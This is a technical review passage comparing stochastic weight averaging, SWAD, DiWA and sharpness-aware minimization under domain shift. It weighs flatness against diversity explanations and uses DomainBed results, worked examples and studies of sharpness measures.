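Guo and colleagues conclude that averaging reduces variance and does not always find wider optima. Their ablations support the view that averaging helps most when the weights are still moving, but their other evidence is weaker. They infer from low test accuracy on graphs and text that SWA did not find wider optima there, which assumes that width and accuracy are correlated. They also note that the average always beat its worst member, but an average could do this without cancelling much noise.

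The most systematic study of averaging within a single run is *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025), which added averaging to a well-tuned optimizer on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical image reconstruction. The averaged weights needed, on average, 78% as many steps as the ordinary weights to reach the target validation score. At the end of training, they were only slightly better than the ordinary weights.

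The reason appears to be the learning-rate schedule. Averaged checkpoints from a long run performed much like the weights of a run whose learning rate decayed sooner. On one speech model, Ajroldi and colleagues compared no decay, decay to half the peak rate and decay to zero. Averaging helped substantially with little or no decay and hardly at all with decay to zero. Decay also removes noise, so it leaves less for averaging to remove. Averaging without decay was worse than decay alone on every task except medical image reconstruction, where the results varied widely.

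This matters for DomainBed because its ERM baseline trains at a constant learning rate. ERM might get part of the reported gain from averaging by decaying the rate, though the evidence for this comes from tasks without domain shift or pretrained weights. But decay does not always replace averaging. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Izmailov and colleagues, SWA beat SGD with a decayed rate by 0.6 to 1.4 points for the same number of epochs. Those experiments kept the momentum and weight decay that Guo and colleagues removed.

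### The length of the averaging window

Cha and colleagues varied SWAD's window and the number of checkpoints in it. The table gives the mean target accuracy on PACS and VLCS for these variants, all trained at a constant learning rate.

| Averaging window | One checkpoint every 100 steps | Every step |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 4,000 to 5,000 | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| Start and end chosen by validation loss | 82.2 | 83.0 |

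In the fixed window, going from about ten checkpoints to a thousand gained only 0.1 points, as expected from the correlation formula if the noise changes slowly. Dense sampling helped more in the window chosen by validation, but the VLCS result without dense sampling had a standard error of 0.7. On PACS alone, an exponential moving average, which favors recent checkpoints, scored 85.5, against 85.3 for ERM and 87.1 for SWAD. The moving average should have done better if averaging only had to remove fast noise.

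By contrast, Ajroldi and colleagues found that an averaging window of about 1% of training was best for reaching a target score quickly. Their networks mostly had to learn from scratch, so older weights were out of date. A fine-tuned network starts with useful weights, so averaging in old checkpoints does less harm.

Old checkpoints may even help by keeping the average closer to the pretrained weights. Suppose training without noise moves a weight from its pretrained value toward the source minimum, and let $\tau$ be the learning rate times the curvature times the number of steps. The final weight has covered a fraction $1-e^{-\tau}$ of the distance, while the average over the whole run has covered $1-(1-e^{-\tau})/\tau$. These are 63% and 37% for $\tau=1$, and nearly 100% and 90% for $\tau=10$. Averaging therefore reduces movement in flat directions, where the source data constrain the weights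 least, and has little effect in steep ones.

Arpit and colleagues cite a theoretical result that averaging acts like a penalty on large weight changes in regression. They suggest this effect may help under domain shift, but say the idea needs more investigation. Such a penalty would change the network's bias instead of cancelling variation, and it could account for some of the extra gain that the six-run ensemble lacks. It cannot be the main cause of SWAD's gain, because SWAD leaves out the earliest checkpoints and still scored 0.4 points above the moving average.

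## Sharpness-aware training as a test of the two accounts

Averaging the checkpoints of a run both reduces noise and reaches flatter regions, so it is hard to tell which of the two raises accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, helps to separate the two effects because it favors flat regions without averaging weights. It trains a single network to minimize the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights, which is the robust empirical loss in the flatness bound.

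### How SAM updates the weights

Finding the exact worst perturbation at every step would take too long, so SAM treats the loss $\mathcal L$ near the current weights $\theta$ as a plain slope. On a slope, the highest point within distance $\rho$ lies straight uphill:

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)}{\|\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)\|}.$$

SAM then computes the gradient at $\theta+\hat\epsilon$ and applies it to the original weights, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal L(\theta+\hat\epsilon)$. Each update needs two gradient computations instead of one. For small $\rho$, the gradient at the uphill point is approximately the gradient of $\mathcal L(\theta)+\rho\|\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)\|$, so SAM penalizes steep slopes. Because slopes get steep quickly around a sharp minimum, this penalty pushes the weights towards flatter minima.

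In a bowl with a single weight and loss $\frac12hx^2$, the SAM update is $x\leftarrow x-\eta h(x+\rho\,\mathrm{sign}(x))$. This adds a push of size $\eta h\rho$ to ordinary gradient descent, which is ten times stronger at curvature $h=40$ than at $h=4$. The push does not fade near the minimum, so the weight ends up jumping from one side of the minimum to the other, at a distance of $\eta h\rho/(2-\eta h)$ from it. With a learning rate of 0.01 and $\rho=0.05$, this distance is 0.0125 at $h=40$ and about 0.001 at $h=4$. The last weights of a SAM run may therefore lie away from the centre of their region, and averaging could still help.

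### What each account predicts

If averaging helps because it finds flat regions, a SAM network that is as flat as an averaged one, with a similar training loss, should do about as well on the target domain. Averaging SAM checkpoints should give an even flatter network, and its target accuracy should be at least as high.

On the variance account, SAM should help less than averaging, because it returns one network and nothing cancels that network's errors. The prediction for SAM combined with averaging depends on how SAM changes the members. The next table applies the decomposition to 20 members, without the locality term. The ordinary members have the variance and covariance used earlier, and the other two rows show possible effects of SAM.

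| Members | Squared bias | Variance | Covariance | Error of one network | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.1515 |
| SAM lowers the variance only | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.160 | 0.1505 |
| SAM also raises the shared errors | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.175 | 0.1655 |

In both SAM cases, the members are less diverse, and averaging gains 0.0095 instead of 0.0285. But if SAM only lowers the variance, the average is still slightly better than an average of ordinary networks. SAM makes the average worse only if it increases the errors that members share or moves the members too far apart to average well. Lower diversity alone therefore doesn't explain a worse average.

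### Results on DomainBed

Cha and colleagues trained networks with and without SAM, and with and without SWAD. The table gives accuracy in percent with standard errors over three runs. The ERM row is the quoted DomainBed baseline.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 63.3 |
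| SAM | 85.8 ± 0.2 | 79.4 ± 0.1 | 69.6 ± 0.1 | 43.3 ± 0.7 | 44.3 ± 0.0 | 64.5 |
| SAM with SWAD | 87.1 ± 0.2 | 78.5 ± 0.2 | 69.9 ± 0.1 | 45.3 ± 0.9 | 46.5 ± 0.1 | 65.5 |
| ERM with SWAD | 88.1 ± 0.1 | 79.1 ± 0.1 | 70.6 ± 0.2 | 50.0 ± 0.3 | 46.5 ± 0.1 | 66.9 |

SAM alone scored 1.2 points above the quoted baseline, and Cha and colleagues took this as support for seeking flat minima. Compared with their own ERM runs, which averaged 64.2, SAM gained only 0.3 points while SWAD gained 2.7. SAM beat their ERM runs by about two points on VLCS and OfficeHome but scored 4.5 points lower on TerraIncognita.

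SWAD improved SAM by 1.0 points on average, but the combination is 1.4 points worse than SWAD alone. If the errors on the five datasets are independent, the 1.4-point difference has a standard error of about 0.2, so it is unlikely to be chance. Its size is less certain, because TerraIncognita accounts for two thirds of it and the average difference on the other four datasets is 0.6. SWAD alone is 0.6 to 1.0 points better on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, with standard errors of about 0.2, and the two are equal on DomainNet. The standard errors are also only rough estimates, because they come from three runs.

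In the PACS test that also used held-out source images, SAM scored 97.4 on those images, close to SWAD's 97.7 and above ERM's 96.6. On the target it scored 85.5 ± 0.1, not significantly above ERM's 85.3 ± 0.4 and well below SWAD's 87.1 ± 0.2. SAM therefore achieved most of SWAD's gain over ERM without a domain shift, but almost none of it under one. The flatness account does not explain this, unless SAM's solutions are less flat than SWAD's in a way that matters only for the target.

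### Averaging separate SAM runs

Ramé and colleagues made the same comparison for DiWA on OfficeHome with "Art" as the target. They applied SAM within each training run and then averaged the runs' weights. The uncertainties here are standard deviations over three data splits.

| Method | ERM members | SAM members |
|---|---|---|
| Single selected run | 62.9 ± 1.3 | 63.5 ± 0.5 |
| DiWA, greedy, up to 20 runs | 66.7 ± 0.1 | 65.4 ± 0.1 |
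| DiWA, uniform, 20 runs | 67.3 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.2 |
| DiWA, uniform, 60 runs | 67.7 | 67.4 |

SAM improves a single run by 0.6 points, but this means little because the standard error of the difference is about 0.8. The uniform average of 20 runs is worse by 0.6 points with SAM. That is about three standard errors, but it comes from only one target domain and three splits. With 60 runs the difference is 0.3 points, and there are no error bars. Only the greedy average shows a clear loss, of 1.3 points.

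The table gives stronger evidence that SAM does not replace averaging than that SAM harms it, because the first result is much less sensitive to noise. Averaging 20 runs gained 4.4 points with ERM members and 3.2 with SAM members, while SAM alone gained at most a fraction of that. Most of the gain from averaging on this domain therefore remains after SAM has made each member flatter.

### Lower diversity along a SAM run

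Cha and colleagues conjectured that the combination of SAM and SWAD was weak because SAM restricts how much the weights vary during training, which leaves less diversity for SWAD to average. This explanation relies on variance, although their paper proposed the flatness account for domain shift.

Ramé and colleagues then tested the conjecture on Art. They computed their diversity measure, the ratio of different to simultaneous errors, for pairs of checkpoints from the same run, and found it much lower with SAM than with ERM. They argue that, under covariate shift, the higher accuracy of each SAM checkpoint cannot make up for the lost diversity. They speculate about the cause, citing a report that training CLIP with SAM drastically reduced the rank of its representations, so the features varied along fewer independent directions.

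The measurement confirms that SAM reduces diversity, but not that it increases shared errors. Suppose two checkpoints both misclassify 20 images, and each also misclassifies 5 that the other gets right. The ratio of separate to shared errors is 10/20, or 0.5. If SAM corrects three of each checkpoint's five separate errors, the ratio falls to 0.2, although both checkpoints have improved and their shared errors are unchanged. Explaining why SAM lowers the accuracy of the average would require the number of shared errors with and without SAM. The measurement also compares checkpoints within a run, whereas the DiWA table reports averages of separate runs, which vary in other ways.

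### Two measurements of flatness

The two groups disagree about whether SAM is as flat as an averaged network. Cha and colleagues measured flatness as the mean rise in loss at random points around the weights. They compared ERM, SAM, two versions of SWA, and SWAD on all four PACS targets, using both source and target data. SAM and SWA were flatter than ERM on average, and SWAD was the flattest in every test. If these measurements are right, SAM's lower accuracy is consistent with the flatness account, because SAM is also less flat than SWAD.

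Ramé and colleagues computed the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, for networks trained on three OfficeHome domains and tested on the fourth, Art. By this measure, networks trained with SAM were about as flat as the moving average or flatter, on both the source and target data, but the moving average was more accurate on the target. Averaging the checkpoints of a SAM run gave the flattest network, but that network was less accurate than the moving average of an ordinary run.

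The two measures are closely related. For a random direction and a small distance $\gamma$, the slope cancels out on average and only the curvature contributes, so the mean rise in loss is

$$\mathbb E[\mathcal L(\theta')-\mathcal L(\theta)]\approx\frac{\gamma^2}{2d}\operatorname{tr}(H),$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. At small distances, the two measures must therefore rank any two networks the same way. But with 23 million weights and a trace of 1,000, moving a distance of 10 raises the loss by only 0.002, and a rise of 0.2 takes a distance of nearly 100. At such distances the loss may no longer follow a parabola, and the test can pick up walls that the trace at the centre does not reflect. The networks also differ. SWAD leaves out the early checkpoints, which the moving average includes, and the datasets and SAM settings were not the same. Neither group applied both measures to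 the same networks, so the disagreement remains open.

Ramé and colleagues found that combining SAM with averaging gave a flatter result than either method alone, but lower accuracy than averaging alone. This is harder to explain by flatness, because it does not depend on whether SAM or averaging is flatter. It is direct evidence that extra flatness can come with lower target accuracy, though only for one target domain.

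### How SAM's minima differ from averaged ones

In *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022) compared SWA and SAM without domain shift, because Cha and colleagues had already covered domain generalization. They first trained networks from the same initial weights and measured the loss along the straight lines between the solutions. SWA's solution was in the same low-loss region as the ordinary solution, which lay near the region's edge. SAM's solution was in a different region, separated by a high loss barrier.

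The loss a tenth of the way from the SAM solution towards the ordinary one was about twice the loss at the same distance in the opposite direction. For SWA, the two losses were about equal. This comparison is a little unfair to SAM because the loss barrier lies in the direction of the ordinary solution. But along the line between SAM's final weights and the average of its checkpoints, the final weights were also close to a steep rise in loss, while the average was in a flatter place. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that SAM finds a better region and then moves back and forth within it, as ordinary training does. The one-weight example above shows how this can happen even without noise.

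They also measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian on CIFAR-100, an image task, and on Code2, where a graph network summarizes Python code. CIFAR-100 accuracy and Code2 F1 score are in percent.

| Task and measure | Ordinary training | SWA | SAM | Averaged SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, largest eigenvalue | 673 | 265 | 237 | 117 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 80.9 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
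| Code2, largest eigenvalue | 16.65 | 16.79 | 11.31 | 9.96 |
| Code2, F1 score | 15.7 | 16.6 | 16.3 | 16.8 |

On CIFAR-100, the flatter networks are also more accurate, as the flatness account predicts. On Code2, SWA improved the score more than SAM did, even though it did not reduce the largest eigenvalue. Averaging can therefore help without making the solution flatter, at least by this measure. SAM ended at a saddle point on Code2, where the loss falls in some directions, and averaging its checkpoints moved the solution away from it.

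Their broader comparison covers 42 tasks in vision, language and graph learning. For each task, they tuned SAM's radius and the point at which averaging started on validation data, and ran at least three random seeds. On the ten language tasks, SAM was best in seven, while SWA was never best and often made no difference. On the 12 graph tasks, SWA improved on ordinary training in 10 and SAM in only four. If both methods worked only by finding flat minima, we might expect them to succeed on the same tasks.

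Averaging SAM's checkpoints beat the worse of SWA and SAM in 39 of the 42 tasks. By the reported scores, it beat the better of the two in only about half of the tasks, often by less than the standard error. The clearest gains came on CIFAR-100 and some graph tasks. On CIFAR-100, averaged SAM was 0.4 points better than SAM with a wide residual network and 0.5 points better with an MLP-Mixer. So SAM and averaging can be complementary without domain shift. It would be useful to see, on the same family of benchmarks, whether the combination stops helping when the test data come from another domain. Cha and colleagues measured source accuracy on PACS, but only for SAM and SWAD separately.

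### Replies in defence of flatness

The combined runs may have used poor settings. Cha and colleagues tuned SAM on its own with DomainBed's hyperparameter search, but used default settings when they combined it with SWAD. Kaddour and colleagues stress that SAM depends strongly on its radius, and the best radius for a single network may not be the best for networks that will be averaged. Poor settings could account for part of the 1.4 points, but probably not all of them, because CORAL combined with SWAD also used default settings and still did slightly better than SWAD alone.

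SAM's 43.3 on TerraIncognita also lowers its average. *DGSAM* (2025) lists 47.0 there for GSAM, a variant of SAM. GSAM averages 65.2 over the five datasets, and nearly all of its 0.7-point advantage over SAM comes from TerraIncognita. Another variant, Lookbehind-SAM, averages 64.7. Both variants are still below SWAD's 66.9.

GSAM and SAGM are variants of SAM that address a weakness in its objective. SAM minimizes only the loss at the perturbed point, and at small radii that loss can be lower for a sharp minimum than for a flat one. GSAM also reduces the gap between the perturbed and ordinary losses, but according to *Sharpness-Aware Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2023), it does so by increasing the ordinary loss, which harms generalization. That paper's method, SAGM, aims to lower both losses and the gap between them at the same time by making the gradients of the two losses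 point in similar directions. It takes no more computation than SAM.

*Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (Aizawa and Hayashi, 2025) later found no advantage for SAGM but a large one for SAM. It used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels. The table gives accuracy in percent with standard deviations over three seeds.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Mean |
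|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.2 ± 0.8 | 75.4 ± 1.0 | 55.3 ± 0.7 | 42.1 ± 0.4 | 63.7 |
| SAM | 84.7 ± 0.4 | 76.8 ± 0.4 | 60.8 ± 0.2 | 44.6 ± 0.5 | 66.7 |
| SAGM | 83.7 ± 0.7 | 76.3 ± 0.5 | 60.3 ± 0.2 | 46.0 ± 1.6 | 66.6 |

SAM gained three points here, about as much as SWAD gains with the usual backbone. It also helped on TerraIncognita, so its weak result there in the earlier experiments is not a general property of the method. However, Aizawa and Hayashi did not test weight averaging, and their ERM baseline is low, so averaging might also have gained more than usual.

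SAM's gains need not come from flatness either. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024) found that SAM outperformed SGD on OfficeHome, PACS and VLCS. For example, SAM scored 70.9% against SGD's 68.7% on Art, and 77.6% against 74.8% on the SUN09 photos in VLCS. The paper attributes these gains to SAM learning better features in a more balanced way.

Sharpness-based training has beaten weight averaging in domain adaptation, a related problem where unlabelled target images are available during training. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) compares the two on four OfficeHome source-target pairs, starting from a method that combines a classification loss with an adversarial loss. Smoothing only the classification loss raised accuracy by 2.4 points to 61.6%, while SWAD raised it by 1.2 points to 60.4%. The paper argues that SWAD is at a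 disadvantage because weight averaging cannot smooth only one of the losses. This shows that flatness-seeking methods can outperform averaging under domain shift, but the adversarial loss makes the comparison a poor guide to DomainBed.

### The trade-off between sharpness and diversity

Lu, Liu and colleagues (*Sharpness-diversity tradeoff*, 2024) studied how SAM affects prediction ensembles. They trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with different SAM radii and tested them on the original images and corrupted versions. They measured sharpness as the worst-case rise in training loss under weight perturbations, which they scaled so that rescaling the weights without changing the predictions does not affect the measure. They measured diversity mainly as the rate at which two members disagree, divided by the members' average error.

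Larger SAM radii gave flatter members, which were more accurate on corrupted images but less diverse. The pattern held for all three datasets and for two other measures of diversity, and it was steeper for narrow networks and for networks with many weights removed. The ensemble improvement rate, which is the share of the members' average error that the ensemble removes, also fell. For example, if members with an error of 20% form an ensemble with an error of 15%, the rate is 25%. If SAM lowers these errors to 18% and 14.4%, the rate falls to 20%, although the ensemble has improved. Lu and colleagues conclude that reducing the members' sharpness benefits the ensemble as a whole, but that the loss of diversity limits the benefit.

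Their theory proves the loss of diversity for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, noise-free labels and a random starting point with variance $\sigma^2$. The main idea is visible for a single direction with curvature $h$. SAM without the normalization of the gradient multiplies the distance to the correct weight by $1-\eta h-\eta\rho h^2$ at each step, so after $k$ steps the variance between members is

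$$\sigma^2\,(1-\eta h-\eta\rho h^2)^{2k}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, a curvature of 4 and 50 steps, 1.7% of the initial variance remains without SAM and 0.3% with $\rho=0.1$. SAM shrinks the differences caused by the members' starting points faster. The full theorem averages this effect over all directions of the random data and gives upper and lower bounds on sharpness. Sharpness also falls as $\rho$ grows.

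However, the mean error of the members shrinks by the same factor at each step. In this model, SAM therefore improves both the ensemble and its members, as in the case above where SAM lowers the variance without changing the shared errors. The theory explains why averaging gains less with SAM members, but not why SAM with SWAD is worse than SWAD. The theorem also assumes that all diversity comes from different starting points, whereas the members of a weight average start from the same point. The experiments do not have these restrictions, but they test ensembles of predictions, using networks trained from random weights.

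Lu and colleagues found that training members on different data can recover some of the diversity. A second theorem shows that members trained with SAM on separate subsets are more diverse at a given level of sharpness. Their method, SharpBalance, trains each member on all the data but applies SAM only to examples that are sharp for the other members, meaning those with a large gradient. SharpBalance ensembles beat both ordinary and SAM ensembles on all three datasets, by a margin that grew with the severity of the corruption. They also beat the "ensemble of averages" of Arpit and colleagues. Choosing the examples added about 1% to the training time.

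### Training for flat and diverse members together

If SAM reduces diversity, one remedy is to reward diversity during training. *Diversity-Aware Agnostic Ensemble of Sharpness Minimizers* (2024) argues that applying SAM to a whole ensemble, as if it were one model, can make its members less diverse. It proposes seeking flatness for each member separately and adding a mechanism to keep them different.

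*Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2025) trains four members together. Each member takes an uphill step as in SAM, and the loss includes a diversity term computed from the probabilities that the members assign to wrong classes. This is meant to make the members agree on the correct class while spreading their remaining probability over different wrong ones. In the decomposition, this would lower the covariance without raising the bias.

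They fine-tuned an image model on 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each, using LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights. Their method averaged 73.6%, compared with 70.5% for SAM and 68.2% for a Bayesian method that seeks flatness but has no diversity term. The gap of more than five points between the two Bayesian methods suggests that diversity adds a lot to the benefit of flatness. The gain over ordinary training is smaller than the reported average implies. The paper gives an average of 68.4% for plain LoRA, but the 19 scores it lists average 72.0%, which is above SAM and only 1.6 points below the new method. On six commonsense reasoning tasks with the language model LLaMA-2, the method averaged 79.7%, against 78.8% for the best alternative.

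These results show that flatness and diversity can be compatible goals for an ensemble. They do not show whether the same training would help a weight average, because Pham and colleagues average predictions and do not measure accuracy on an unseen domain. A diversity term acts on the members' outputs and does not keep their weights close, so it could push the weights out of the shared region that weight averaging needs.

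## How well flatness and diversity predict the gain

Sharpness-aware training and the joint training of Pham and colleagues aim for flatness and diversity. Both quantities could also help predict which networks, or averages of networks, will do well on a new domain. Someone with 20 fine-tuned networks and no labels from the target domain has to decide whether to average them and which ones to use. Flatness or diversity would help if she could compute it without those labels and it ranked her options correctly.

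Researchers can use flatness to rank both single networks and averages. Diversity can help them predict how much an average will improve on its members, but not how well the members perform.

### The rescaling problem and adaptive sharpness

A measure used to predict accuracy should give the same value to two networks that make identical predictions, but ordinary sharpness does not. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* for networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights that enter a ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing the weights that leave it by the same number can change the sharpness but not the output.

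A small example has one hidden unit, with output $f(x)=b\max(ax,0)$, and one training example, $x=1$ with correct output 1. For positive $a$, the loss is $\frac12(ab-1)^2$. Any positive weights with $ab=1$ fit the training example perfectly and compute the same function, $\max(x,0)$. The trace of the Hessian at such a minimum is $a^2+b^2$, which varies among these minima.

| Weights $(a,b)$ | Hessian trace | Highest loss within distance 0.1 | Trace after scaling by weight size |
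|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\ 1)$ | 2 | 0.011 | 2 |
| $(10,\ 0.1)$ | 100.01 | 0.50 | 2 |

The second network computes the same function as the first, but its Hessian trace is 50 times larger. Dinh and colleagues proved that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling can make the largest Hessian eigenvalue at a minimum arbitrarily large, provided the Hessian is not zero. Another definition of flatness is the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. In these networks, that volume is infinite at every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers, so it can't be used to compare them.

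The flatness measures in the averaging debate, Cha and colleagues' mean rise in loss and the Hessian trace that Ramé and colleagues used, both change when the weights are rescaled, even if the predictions stay the same. A ResNet-50 has a further symmetry, because batch normalization cancels any scaling of the convolution before it. Doubling that convolution's weights leaves the predictions unchanged but divides the curvature in those weights by four.

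Batch normalization's scale symmetry probably does not explain why Cha and colleagues found SWAD flatter than ERM. Their networks start from the same pretrained weights and move only a short way, so their weight norms should be similar. By the triangle inequality, the averaged weights also cannot have a larger norm than their members do on average. Since convolution weights with a smaller norm look sharper under batch normalization, the symmetry should make the averaged network look slightly sharper. It could more easily distort comparisons between networks trained with different weight decay, which directly changes the norm of the weights.

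Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, repairs the rescaling problem by perturbing each weight in proportion to its size. Its worst-case form is

$$S_{\max}^{\rho}(w)=\max_{\|\delta/|w|\,\|\le\rho}\mathcal L(w+\delta)-\mathcal L(w),$$

where the division is weight by weight. If the perturbations are random instead, the expected rise for small $\rho$ is $\frac{\rho^2}{2}\sum_iw_i^2H_{ii}$, where $H_{ii}$ is the curvature along weight $i$. In the example the sum is $a^2b^2+b^2a^2=2$ for both networks, as the last column of the table shows.

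Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues showed in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) that adaptive sharpness is invariant to the main rescalings of residual networks and vision transformers. But it still depends on the scale of the logits. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its logits by a constant above 1 pushes both the cross-entropy loss and the sharpness towards zero without changing any predicted class. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after dividing each image's logits by their standard deviation.

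### Sharpness and error in modern networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether flatter networks have lower test error, using adaptive sharpness to avoid the rescaling problem. They computed it on training images without augmentation and compared it with test error using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper of any two networks always has the higher error and −1 if it always has the lower error.

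| Networks | What differs between them | Relation between sharpness and error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet from random weights | augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate of a final fine-tuning stage | near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP networks, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet | learning rate, epochs, weight decay, augmentation | no useful ranking on ImageNet, negative on three shifted test sets |
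| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned on sentence pairs | random seed only | at most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 networks and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation | 0.30 or −0.36 for ResNets, depending on logit scaling; as low as −0.68 for transformers |

The CLIP result matters most for weight averaging because it uses the networks that Wortsman and colleagues trained for model soups. The sharper networks had lower error on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, a set of photos chosen to be difficult. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate. Higher rates led to flatter networks but also moved the weights further from the pretrained CLIP features, which work better on shifted images. Sharpness therefore reflected the learning rate, and a higher rate helps in some situations and harms in others.

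The BERT models are a cleaner test because they share one training recipe and have nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test data. Their accuracy varies widely on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which word-matching shortcuts fail, and ranged from 5% to 55% on one part of it. It would be very useful to predict these differences from source data, but sharpness had essentially no relation to the models' error.

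The CIFAR-10 result is more favorable to flatness as a predictor. Andriushchenko and colleagues kept only networks with at most 1% training error, so that the measure would reflect curvature and not a remaining slope. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, sharper networks had higher test error, and the relation failed only across different augmentations. Comparing an average with its own checkpoints is more like comparing networks within one augmentation group. On corrupted images, however, the pattern was less clear, and for vision transformers they found no strong positive relation even within groups.

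They did not test weight averages. Their results are strong evidence against ranking arbitrary networks by flatness, but they do not rule out the narrower claim that the increase in flatness from averaging goes with an increase in accuracy. The SAM results count against this claim, because averaging SAM checkpoints gave a flatter network that was less accurate on the target.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also gave a reason why no single sharpness measure should work for all data. They studied a linear predictor whose coefficients $\beta_i=u_iv_i$ are products of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness at a minimum equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest one. For example, $\beta=(2,0,0,0)$ is flatter on average than $\beta=(0.7,0.7,0.7,0.7)$ (2 against 2.8) but sharper in the worst case (2 against 0.7). Average-case sharpness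 predicts test error better when only a few inputs matter, and worst-case sharpness predicts it better when all of them matter a little. When they trained 200 such predictors on a problem with few relevant inputs, average-case sharpness had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss.

Theory for small networks also suggests that flatness does not reliably predict generalization. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) identifies three situations in two-layer ReLU networks. In the first, flatness provably implies good generalization. In the second, some of the flattest networks generalize badly, and training for flatness fails too. In the third, some of the flattest networks generalize badly, but training for flatness still finds ones that generalize well. The third case shows that an algorithm like SAM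 can succeed even when sharpness is a poor predictor of generalization, so it must be doing something besides lowering sharpness.

### Flatness measures since 2025

Some newer work reports better results for flatness, mostly without a domain shift. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026) derives an exact Hessian trace for the last convolutional layer of an image network, which earlier work had to estimate by random sampling. It reports that its flatness measure correlates strongly with the gap between training and test performance on standard image benchmarks.

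The formula also shows what such a trace responds to. For one image it is

$$\operatorname{tr}(H)=\|\bar\phi\|^2\sum_j\hat y_j(1-\hat y_j),$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$ and $\bar\phi$ is the average of the layer's input features over the image. With two classes and a top probability of 0.9, the sum is 0.18. At 0.99 it is about 0.02, so a more confident network can appear nine times flatter while choosing the same class. Taleghani and colleagues therefore build a relative measure from this trace that accounts for the layer's scaling symmetries. Confidence on source images says little about whether a network will be right on sketches, so a good correlation on standard benchmarks need not carry over to a new domain.

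Peng and colleagues also tested their flatness bound on ordinary CIFAR-10. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both sharp and flat networks can generalize perfectly in synthetic tasks, and relates the difference in sharpness to the shape of the boundary between classes.

The most relevant recent test is *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026). Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues trained three types of small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many hyperparameter settings. They computed each measure from source data, used it to choose one run from each of 26 groups, and tested the chosen runs on images with added noise, blur and other changes. Their score, normalized regret, is 0 for the best run in the group and 1 for the worst.

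| Rule for choosing the run | Mean normalized regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness adjusted for weight size | 0.132 | 0.084 to 0.188 |
| Size of the loss gradient with respect to the input | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.189 |
| Ordinary sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097 to 0.196 |
| Source validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 |

This is the best evidence that sharpness measured on source data can help choose a network for shifted images. Choosing by sharpness worked clearly better than choosing at random and slightly better than choosing by source validation accuracy, though the intervals for sharpness and validation accuracy overlap widely. Ordinary sharpness did nearly as well as the adjusted version, which fits the view that rescaling matters little among networks trained in similar ways.

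Nakai and colleagues ranked the runs by the gap between training accuracy and shifted accuracy, which can favor a network with lower shifted accuracy. For example, a run with 80% training accuracy and 60% shifted accuracy has a smaller gap than one with 100% and 75%. The risk looks small in the main comparison, which includes only runs with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln2\approx0.69$, so each of these runs can misclassify at most about 1.4% of its training images. But Nakai and colleagues did not fix this threshold in advance, and some of their conclusions about other measures change without it.

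They also found that forecasts were unreliable when runs differed only in learning rate. In the architecture they examined most closely, many measures ranked pairs of such runs no better than chance, and some did worse. Andriushchenko and colleagues found the same difficulty in the CLIP networks. This is a serious problem for DiWA, whose members differ in learning rate by design. The study covers only single networks and artificial corruptions, and the results might differ for averaged networks or for a change from photos to sketches.

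### What ratio-error measures

The diversity account predicts more specifically that a weight average gains more over its members when their errors differ more. Ramé and colleagues tested this with the ratio-error, the number of different errors divided by the number of simultaneous errors. Suppose two networks classify 100 images, and both are right on 50, both are wrong on 30 and only one is right on 20. The ratio-error is then 20/30, or 0.67.

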